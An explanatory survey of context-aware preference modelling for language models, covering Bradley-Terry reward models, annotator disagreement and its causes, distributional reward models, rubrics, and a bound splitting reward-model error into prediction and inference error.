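# Context-Aware Preference Modelling: Does It Help When Human Preferences Are Diverse and Inconsistent?

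## Preference feedback, reward models and what counts as context

Context-aware preference modelling is a group of methods for predicting which of two answers from a language model people will prefer, given a description of the circumstances as well as the question and answers. The circumstances might be who is asking, what the answer is for, or what standard to judge it by. These methods address a problem with the usual way of training chatbots, in which companies pay people to compare answers and then train the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. Nobody records the reasons for these choices, and a different person, or the same person with a different purpose, would often have chosen the other answer.

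"Context" here means any information, other than the prompt (the user's request) and the answers themselves, that can change which answer people prefer. Context is "hidden" when it influenced the choice of an annotator (a person paid to compare answers) but the model trained on that choice did not receive it.

### From choices to a reward model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors as annotators and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Annotators then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise choices, so ranking nine answers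 yields 36. The team used these choices to train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single score for a prompt and an answer. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from its starting point, because a reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those in its training data.

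Researchers use a reward model mainly because human judgments are expensive to collect. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had at most 60,000 human judgments per task but ran two million training episodes, each of which needed a score. They asked people to compare outputs rather than rate them because people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained ratings. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as ratings.

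A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the choices to the scores. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Suppose two answers score 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73 annotators in 100 will pick the first answer. A difference of 2 gives 88 in 100, and equal scores give 50. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked the first answer and 1.31 if the annotator picked the second. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning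 with Reward Models* that only the differences between scores matter. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would therefore fit the choices equally well.

Conversely, if 73 of 100 annotators pick the first answer, the best-fitting scores differ by about 1. The difference is the same whether the other 27 were careless or judged the answer well for a different use they had in mind.

The method nevertheless works. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Direct preference optimisation, a later method that *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes as a standard alternative for open-weight models, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Information that the pairs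 leave out is still unavailable to the model. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human preference with an automatic check, such as a known solution or a set of software tests. Hidden context causes the most trouble in tasks that have no such check.

### What a bare choice leaves out

Preference data records which answer an annotator chose, but not why. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles using annotators' choices among four summaries. The model learned to copy, taking 71% of its sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news whole from the source. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) explains that the company had only asked annotators to ensure accuracy. The recorded choices do not show whether annotators  preferred copied sentences because they are usually true or looked for them as a quick way to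 check a summary. Ziegler and colleagues thought that accuracy could not fully explain the choices, since annotators also preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, 96% of the time for Reddit posts.

Annotators also disagree with one another. The InstructGPT annotators agreed on about 73% of comparisons, even though most had passed a screening test and all worked from detailed instructions. They may have disagreed partly because they had not written the prompts and had to infer what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences could differ from what the user intended.

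An answer can also be better than another by one standard and worse by a different one. An annotator may be sure that one summary is more accurate and the other more complete, yet have no principled way to choose between them. Instructions can specify which standard takes priority, but the choice then depends on the instructions. For InstructGPT, annotators put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A helpful answer to a dangerous request could therefore be preferred in the training data but not in the evaluation, even if every annotator followed the instructions.

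Collecting more labels and averaging them helps correct errors caused by slips of attention. It helps much less when annotators have different purposes in mind, because the averaged preference may not suit any of those purposes.

### Judgments that reverse when circumstances change

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) explain the problem using Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" and "non-basic" value judgments. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen called a judgment basic if it is supposed to apply "under all conceivable circumstances", and non-basic otherwise. Pitis and colleagues argue that many, perhaps most, comparisons require annotators to make a non-basic judgment. Which answer is better may depend on the user's education for a technical question, on whether the user is a doctor for a medical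 question, and on where the user lives for a question about etiquette. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a cautious answer may be right in a safety-critical setting and annoying in casual conversation.

The distinction matters because added context can resolve only disagreements about non-basic judgments. These judgments rest on presumptions about the facts, so people can discuss them rationally, as Longato (2019) stresses in *I giudizi di valore in Amartya Sen tra filosofia pratica ed economia*. Two annotators who disagree about a medical answer may be picturing different patients, and may agree once they know who asked. If they disagree about a basic judgment, no further fact about the situation will bring them together, and added context can at most record whose values are involved.

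InstructGPT's developers encountered a non-basic judgment of this sort early on. They asked annotators to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but stopped because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Toxic text, for example, does harm in a public chatbot but may be useful for training a toxicity detector.

Pitis and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which a user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Answer A covers vitamin C, manganese and dietary fibre, and traces the topping to Sam Panopoulos in 1960s Canada. Answer B covers sales, consumer choice and supply chains. For this same prompt, A is better if the user is a high school student finishing a project for a nutrition class, where the teacher expects credible nutritional facts and some history. B is better if the student is preparing for a national business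 studies competition and has to analyse a product's effect on its industry.

Suppose each answer leads by 2 points in the setting it suits. Nutrition students then pick A 88% of the time and business students pick it 12% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the pooled choices split evenly, and an ordinary reward model, which receives only the prompt and the answers, learns that A and B are equally good, although nearly every student had a clear favourite. If 70% of the students come from the nutrition class, A wins 65% of the pooled comparisons and gets the higher score for everybody, so the business students get A even though most of them prefer B.

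The example is tidier than most real cases. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both answers to fit two criteria it had already chosen, for a dataset designed so that every preference can reverse. (Neither answer is actually a five-paragraph essay. Each is a single paragraph describing what "this essay" will cover.) In ordinary data, one answer is often worse for any plausible user, and extra context then makes little difference.

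### The forms of context and the two-step procedure

Researchers have written context down in several ways:

- A **criterion** states one requirement by which to judge an answer. For the business student it is that the essay "considers the economic impact of pineapple on pizza on the food industry".
- A **scenario** describes the situation that led to the prompt, such as the student's competition and what its rules demand. The reader has to work out what follows for the answer.
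- A **profile** describes a user and is meant to hold across many prompts, most of which will have nothing to do with pizza.
- A **system prompt** is a standing instruction to the model, usually from the developer of an application, that applies to every conversation in it.

These forms overlap, and one can often translate between them. For example, the competition scenario implies the economic criterion. They differ mostly in how many prompts they cover and how much interpretation they leave to the judge. Liu and colleagues broaden context further, letting a reward model optionally take a reference answer or a knowledge base. This makes sense for reasoning tasks, where the missing information is often the solution.

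Pitis and colleagues treat a prompt as a partial description of what the user intends. Adding a context $z$ to the prompt $x$ gives a fuller description, and the Bradley-Terry formula carries over with one more input:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,z,y_1) - r(x,z,y_2)\big).$$

Mathematically, then, context is just an addition to the prompt. The practical difference is who supplies it. Users rarely describe their circumstances in full, but a developer, an annotator or another model may be able to fill in the rest.

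This leads to a two-step procedure. The first step is to establish the context by asking the user, reading it from a system prompt, having annotators record it, or inferring it from the prompt or the user's earlier choices. The second is to judge the answers given that context, which can be done by a context-aware reward model, which takes the context as an input, or by an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to score or compare answers. For the pizza essay, the first step establishes that the student is entering a business competition, and the second scores A and B as entries.

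The first step can leave the context uncertain. If a developer thinks it 70% likely that the student is in the nutrition class, they can score each answer in both settings and weight the scores by the probability of each setting. With the earlier 2-point leads, A leads by $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.8$. A business student would still get the wrong essay, but the 70% is now an explicit assumption that the developer can check against data or replace by asking the student one question.

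A sceptic could object that finding the right context may be as hard as predicting the preference directly, in which case the extra step gains nothing. Pitis and colleagues accept that the difficulty shifts to finding the context, and prove that the total error is at most the error from that step plus the error from predicting the preference given the context. They hypothesise that a prompt has fewer plausible contexts than possible answers, so annotators may use their time better if they spend some of it recording context. This is plausible for the pizza essay, where one short sentence of context determines which answer is better, but less obviously true for a request for advice about a marriage.

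### From ambiguous labels to rubrics

Concern about inconsistent preference judgments is about as old as RLHF for language models. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that judging a summary is "both subjective and multidimensional", and that even honest annotators, themselves included, found it hard to be consistent. They suggested less ambiguous tasks, such as asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people who disagree about the worst flaw may still agree that each has found a real one. Pitis and colleagues quote this passage as a forerunner of their own approach, but they inserted the words about "contextual information". Ziegler and colleagues proposed having annotators explain their judgments, which is related to stating the context but different from it.

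Explicit standards came next, when Glaese and colleagues (2022) gave annotators several written rules and collected a separate preference for each. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a way to improve label quality. Also in 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a model critique and revise its own answers against a list of written principles, which reduced the need for human comparisons. System prompts followed in commercial products in 2023. In 2024, Pitis and colleagues noted that there was still little published research on how well models judge preferences in context.

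By 2025 and 2026 many researchers had turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria, often weighted, for judging answers to a prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the basic form of the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $s(c_k, x, y)$ measures how well answer $y$ meets criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. They place these methods on a line. At one end are constitutions, fixed principles that apply to every prompt. Further along are methods that generate a fresh rubric or checklist for each prompt, and then systems that revise their criteria as the model in training improves.

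A rubric directly addresses two of the older problems because it gives the reasons for a score and explains how to trade one standard off against another. It does not automatically include the circumstances behind a prompt. In Shan and Shao's general scheme, the rubric generator takes inputs such as the prompt, subject area and language, and the pizza prompt would be the same for both students. A rubric written from that prompt alone can require five paragraphs and an argument in favour of pineapple, but its author would have to guess whether to reward arguments about vitamins or about sales figures.

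## Finding out whether disagreement comes from missing context

Adding context can resolve disagreements between annotators who imagined different circumstances, but not those caused by mistakes or by lasting differences in taste or values. Before collecting context, a team therefore needs some idea of how much of the disagreement comes from missing context, which it can't get from a single label per pair.

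Suppose ten annotators compare the two pizza essays and split five to five. The possible explanations predict different behavior. Half of the annotators may have pictured a nutrition class and half a business competition, in which case they should converge once they know which student is asking. All ten may have found the essays equally good and picked at random, in which case they will often change their answers if asked again next week. Or half may just enjoy reading about vitamins. Annotators with a settled taste will repeat their choice, and hearing about the competition may not change it.

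### What annotators disagree about

Companies usually publish only the majority label for each pair, which hides the disagreement. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators gave each answer its own score from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a difference of 1 between the two scores as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one.

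A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless they all reported a tie or only a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators significantly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The original public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who relied on it would underestimate how often annotators disagree.

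The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check whether they could apply the list consistently. Their agreement was moderate, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.59 and 0.58 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

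| Cause | What annotators split over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Two valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is more pleasing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
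| Capabilities | Refusals because the model cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some annotators missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |

Stated context would most clearly help when annotators disagree because the task is underspecified or because of how complex a response is. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes itself as robust and scalable, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. A sentence about the user's goal would probably settle which is better. An explanation of Schrödinger's cat is too technical for some readers but not others. But these two causes together affect at most 30% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, or roughly 12% and 8% of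 all pairs.

Disagreements about verbosity and format are harder to classify, and they are so common that the overall estimate depends heavily on them. An annotator who picks the shorter answer may be imagining a user in a hurry, or may just dislike long answers. If the user has asked for brevity, annotators can judge by the user's taste instead of their own, so they should agree more. If nobody knows what the user likes, a developer can only record whose taste each label reflects. The same goes for aesthetic taste, except that people would find it harder to say in advance what they will enjoy, for example in a refried bean recipe written in the style of "Jabberwocky".

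Sometimes annotators disagree about format even when they know the setting. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models apply a user's stored preferences in the right settings, kept only cases on which all three annotators agreed. The discarded cases included distinctive formatting styles in formal communication, which some annotators might find readable and others inappropriate.

Disagreements about refusals mostly involve values or policy. If a system prompt tells annotators which policy to apply, they may label consistently while still disagreeing about whether the policy is right. Factual errors call for more careful checking, and a description of the user does not help with that.

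Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and that annotator error causes a minority of them. This is probably right, but they assigned the causes themselves from reading the examples. In one MultiPref pair about whether to give a gold or silver necklace, one answer has 356 words and the other 53. Length is the obvious explanation for a split, but the annotators could have had other reasons.

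### Reward models that do not register the split

An ordinary reward model's scores give little sign that annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One was trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated 1-to-5 scores. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.22 when they diverged, and 1.34 when they significantly preferred opposite answers. The gap was therefore slightly smaller on divisive pairs than on pairs where annotators agreed, but still much larger than the 0.86 on pairs that most annotators considered a tie.

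The size of the lead also did not help identify the divisive pairs. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with significant disagreement has a smaller lead than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. Guessing would score 0.5, and the ordinary reward models, including two large public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's label instead of the aggregated label did not help.

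LLM judges were similarly decisive. On MultiPref, a judge using a standard benchmark prompt picked a winner for 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs with high agreement. Such decisiveness can penalise a model for asking for missing context. The researchers examined the 50 prompts they predicted to be most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge. In six underspecified cases, one of the models asked the user for clarification, and its response lost in five of them.

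### Predicting a range of scores

Collecting several labels for every pair is expensive, so it would be useful to detect hidden context from ordinary preference data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposes doing this with a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The distribution should cover the scores the answer would get as the hidden context varies. The paper also proves that an ordinary reward model combines hidden contexts according to a voting rule called Borda count.

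In the simpler version, each answer has a mean score $m$ and a standard deviation $s$. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first of two answers is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula predicts that 92% of annotators will pick the first answer. If the first answer's standard deviation is 2 instead, the prediction falls to 69%. A second version, called categorical, predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. It can therefore represent an answer that half of people love and half hate.

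Telling whether the spread is large requires comparisons with other answers, because an even split on a single pair could also mean that the two answers are equally good. The nutrition essay would beat some strong essays when nutrition students judged it and lose to some weak ones when business students did. An essay that everyone considered mediocre would lose to the strong essays and beat the weak ones. Preference datasets usually contain few comparisons of any one answer, so the model has to learn this pattern from many similar answers.

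To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, the researchers use

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[m(x,y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[m(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(x,y)^2]}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the mean scores across answers. The denominator is that variance plus the average variance within each answer's score distribution. If the two variances are 3 and 1, $r^2$ is 0.75, so the visible prompt and answer account for three quarters of the variation in scores and, under the model, the rest comes from hidden context.

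Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the measure on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Mixing the two without giving the model the criterion used for each pair creates a hidden context that the researchers know. With the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three sets.

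A working diagnostic should show this fall, but the absolute values are hard to interpret. One version gave 0.53 on the mixed data, the same value the other version gave on the unmixed harmlessness data. A team that got 0.53 on its own data would need a comparison, such as the same version trained on labels that all used one standard, before drawing any conclusion. The measure also cannot identify the cause of a low value. Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context broadly enough to include noise in people's decisions, so careless labelling could lower $r^2$ too.

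The method was less successful on naturally occurring disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained the mean-and-variance version on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, it identified diverging pairs with an AUROC of only 0.549 and 0.573. It predicted annotators' choices 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 66% and 68% for a Bradley-Terry model. Their improved version learns from ties and preference strength, and accounts for annotators giving similar answers similar scores. It matched the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy and raised the AUROC to 0.615 and 0.582. A model that directly predicted the distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These models could help a team choose which pairs to inspect, but they would still flag many pairs on which annotators don't diverge.

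A developer can also use the spread to make a chatbot more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. They counted how often each model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. They also measured how well each model predicted people's helpfulness judgments on harmless prompts.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers harmful reply | Helpfulness accuracy |
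|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, low quantile | Mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models ranked the harmful reply first more often than the standard model did, until the researchers compared replies by a low quantile, the 1st percentile of each reply's score distribution. For example, a harmful reply might have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, because it scores well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness. Its 1st percentile score is about −2.7. A safe reply with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets about −0.2, so it now ranks higher.

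Using a low quantile works for jailbreaks because the developer knows that caution is the right response to disagreement, but with the pizza essays it might favour a bland essay that suits neither student. If the labels record which standard the annotator used, the developer does not have to infer it from the spread. They can train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and decide explicitly how to combine them.

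### Giving evaluators the missing context

The most direct test is to tell people the context and see whether they agree more. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) did this with underspecified prompts. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets needed more context. The models wrote up to ten follow-up questions for each query, with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has hypertension. Human checkers considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the sets of answers realistic.

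The researchers then asked people to compare answers from three pairs of models. Some evaluators saw only the query and the answers, others also saw the context, and a third group saw the context with answers the models had written to suit it. For each pair of models in each condition, three people judged each of 100 examples. The researchers measured agreement as the share of judgments that matched the majority, so a two-to-one split counts as about 67%.

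| Models compared | No context | Context for evaluators | Context for evaluators and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Agreement rose in all six comparisons, by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points, but only the largest rise was statistically significant. In that comparison, both the answers and the information given to evaluators had changed. Giving context only to the evaluators better isolates its effect on their judgments. Agreement then rose by 2.7 to 5.3 points, and none of these rises was significant.

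Context may have helped the evaluators agree on which answer was better, but agreement was still low in every condition. Three people choosing at random would score 63% on this measure if they picked each answer and the tie option equally often, and 75% if they never picked a tie.

The gains might also come from a difference in procedure. Evaluators who received context had to check whether each answer met each stated requirement before giving an overall preference, while the others gave only their preference. A checklist might increase agreement by making people read more carefully, even if the facts about the user made no difference. A generic checklist for the no-context group could have separated the two effects.

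Agreement was higher, at 77% to 83%, when one answer met more of the stated requirements than the other. This suggests that specific requirements give people something fairly objective to agree on. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper's no-context figures are identical to those for LLM judges.

Context can also lead people to agree that neither answer is better. In the comparison of Claude and Llama, the majority called a tie in 4% of decided examples without context and 18% with it. A tie is a good result if both answers suit the user, and it may replace an arbitrary preference for one of them.

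The LLM judges in the same study gained 2.7 to 10.9 points, and all six gains were significant. No later study seems to have replicated the work with human evaluators, but researchers have continued to find that explicit standards make LLM judges more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges write their own rubrics, which reduced inconsistency within pairs by 16.1%. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed more about privacy violations after seeing people's annotations of reference answers.

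LLM judges can agree with each other more without getting better at predicting what the user wants. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of model-written answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written using the person's stored memories and one without them. An LLM judge with access to those memories correctly predicted only 59.6% of people's clear preferences, close to the accuracy of always guessing the more common choice. It also favoured the personalised answers much more often than the users did.

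### Annotators who contradict themselves

The participants in that memory study knew their own circumstances, so missing information about the user can hardly explain changes in their choices. When ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, with their earlier choices hidden, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". The sample is small, some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer, and people may want something different from an answer three days later. Still, the result suggests that even a complete profile would leave many close choices unpredictable.

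In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) compared this sort of inconsistency with disagreement between people. Sixteen annotators labelled 50 texts for each of four language tasks, such as judging whether a text was offensive, and labelled them again two weeks later. They agreed with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and with one another 66.7% of the time. This small gap leaves limited room for stable differences between people. However, the researchers chose texts because they had divided earlier annotators, and none of the tasks involved preferences between answers, so the figures may not apply to preference data.

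Abercrombie and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of agreement. If annotators are consistent over time but disagree with others, they probably have different perspectives. If they are also inconsistent over time, the text may be ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling may be poor. This is sensible in principle, but the researchers' own test did not support it. Two experts labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their labels had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. The experts also found it hard to agree with each other.

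Missing context can also make people contradict themselves. Someone comparing two essays about pizza may choose one on Monday, when they imagine it is for a nutrition student, and the other on Friday, when they imagine a business student. A team could check for this by repeating comparisons both with and without stated context. If people repeat their choices more often when they have the context, its absence was causing some of the inconsistency.

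The format of the question affects the result too. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had one group rate each answer on its own from 1 to 7 and another group compare pairs of answers directly. The two methods gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs. Most of these differences involved a tie under one method, and the preference reversed in only 14.2% of pairs. Because different people did the two tasks, the figures also include ordinary disagreement between people. Separate ratings produced more ties than direct comparisons (41% against 31%), which may partly explain why HelpSteer2 had fewer diverging pairs than MultiPref.

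Even swapping the order of the answers can change a verdict. Feng and colleagues checked whether verdicts stayed the same after a swap, and report that human judges were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. More specific questions may be somewhat easier to answer consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), pairs of annotators rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. Their ratings were within a point of each other 84.1% of the time for form and 78.1% for overall similarity.

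Asking annotators to explain their choices may not reveal the missing context, because their explanations can be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of answers and then justify each choice. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and they failed to notice the swap 91% of the time. One participant had chosen an answer that explained the link between Lucifer and the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

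This shows that people can readily justify a choice they never made, so an explanation written afterwards is weak evidence of what drove the choice. Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose. The result does not prove that the original preferences were arbitrary, because participants could not see the two answers side by side on the justification page, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

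A reward model's accuracy may not reveal unstable labels either. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest left it mostly intact. Close pairs, which people judge least consistently, are therefore good candidates for repeated labelling.

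Explanations are more useful if someone checks them. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues developed a two-round procedure in *VariErr NLI* for separating errors from valid differences in labels of whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators first explain their labels, then judge whether each label and explanation make sense together. With the pizza essays, an annotator might explain that they assumed the student needed sales figures for a competition. The other annotators could then say whether they would make the same choice under that assumption, even if they had pictured a nutrition class.

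## Choosing how specific the context should be

When annotators state their assumptions, a team has to decide how much detail to ask for. An annotator could record that the pizza essay is for a business student, that it is for a competition about a product's effect on its industry, or that the better essay is the one with sales figures. More specific context makes it easier to predict which essay the student will prefer, but it is harder to guess when nobody has written it down, and a chatbot often has only the prompt to work from.

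### Splitting the error in two

Pitis and colleagues formalise this problem as a bound on how wrong a reward model can be. Take one prompt and two answers, A and B. For each context $z$, let $\Delta_z$ be how much better A is than B (negative if B is better), and let $p_z$ be the probability of that context given the prompt. The true average gap between the answers is $\Delta = \sum_z p_z \Delta_z$. The model has its own estimates of the gaps and probabilities, marked with hats, so its error is

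$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z p_z \Delta_z - \sum_z \hat p_z \hat\Delta_z.$$

Now consider a halfway estimate, $\sum_z p_z \hat\Delta_z$, which combines the model's gaps with the true probabilities. Subtracting it and adding it back changes nothing, but lets us regroup the terms:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z p_z(\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z) + \sum_z \hat\Delta_z(p_z - \hat p_z).$$

Errors in opposite directions can cancel. Ignoring the signs rules this out and gives the upper bound:

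$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sum_z p_z\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z|}_{\text{prediction error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p_z - \hat p_z|}_{\text{inference error}}.$$

Prediction error comes from misjudging the answers in a known context, and inference error from misjudging how likely each context is. Suppose that someone asks a technical question, and the model does not know whether they are a beginner or an expert:

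| User | True probability | Estimated probability | True gap | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.7 | 0.5 | +2 | +1.8 |
| Expert | 0.3 | 0.5 | −3 | −2.6 |

The true average is $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 3 = +0.5$, so A is better on average. The model calculates $0.5 \times 1.8 - 0.5 \times 2.6 = -0.4$ and picks B. Its error is 0.9. In the bound, prediction error is $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.26$ and inference error is $1.8 \times 0.2 + 2.6 \times 0.2 = 0.88$, for a total of 1.14. The bound exceeds the actual error because the model underestimated both gaps, and these two mistakes mostly cancel since the gaps have opposite signs.

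The halfway estimate shows that the wrong probabilities caused the reversal. With the right probabilities, the model's imperfect gaps give $0.7 \times 1.8 - 0.3 \times 2.6 = +0.48$, which is almost exactly right. With perfect gaps and the wrong probabilities, the result would be −0.5, and the model would still pick B. More preference labels from known beginners and experts would therefore not have fixed the mistake, but a slightly better estimate of who was asking would have, since the model picks A whenever it assigns a probability of at least 60% to a beginner.

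If the model uses a single guessed context instead of weighing several, inference error is the difference between its estimated gaps in the true context and the guessed one. In this example, mistaking a beginner for an expert gives an error of $1.8 - (-2.6) = 4.4$ points. The error would be zero if the model predicted that both users prefer A by the same amount. Context is therefore most worth recording for prompts where the plausible contexts favour different answers.

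### From no context to a context that names the answer

At one extreme, the model uses no context. There is nothing to infer, so all the error is prediction error, as in ordinary reward modelling. At the other extreme, the context is a sentence such as "The preferred response is B." Prediction is then trivial, but inferring the context is as hard as producing the best answer.

Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes, where more specific contexts lower prediction error but raise inference error. They suggest this trade-off might hold if one context can settle many different comparisons. A system can infer a user's profile once and reuse it for months, but it may need new criteria for every prompt.

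Their evidence comes from giving models a criterion, a scenario or a user profile and measuring how often they predicted the labelled preference. Their own context-aware reward model was right 98.5% of the time with criteria, 96.2% with scenarios and 80.3% with profiles. This is the order they expected, but the three figures are not strictly comparable. They had fine-tuned the model on criteria and scenarios but not on profiles. Other models show a different pattern:

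| Model | Criterion | Scenario | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware reward model | 98.5% | 96.2% | 80.3% |
| Same model before fine-tuning on context | 86.7% | 74.9% | 70.7% |
| UltraRM 13B | 87.6% | 77.3% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.0% | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 73.8% |

For the models without this fine-tuning, most of the drop, 10 to 15 points, comes between criteria and scenarios. Profiles score at most about 4 points lower than scenarios, and slightly higher for the smaller Llama model. Much of the large gap between scenarios and profiles in the first row therefore probably comes from the training data.

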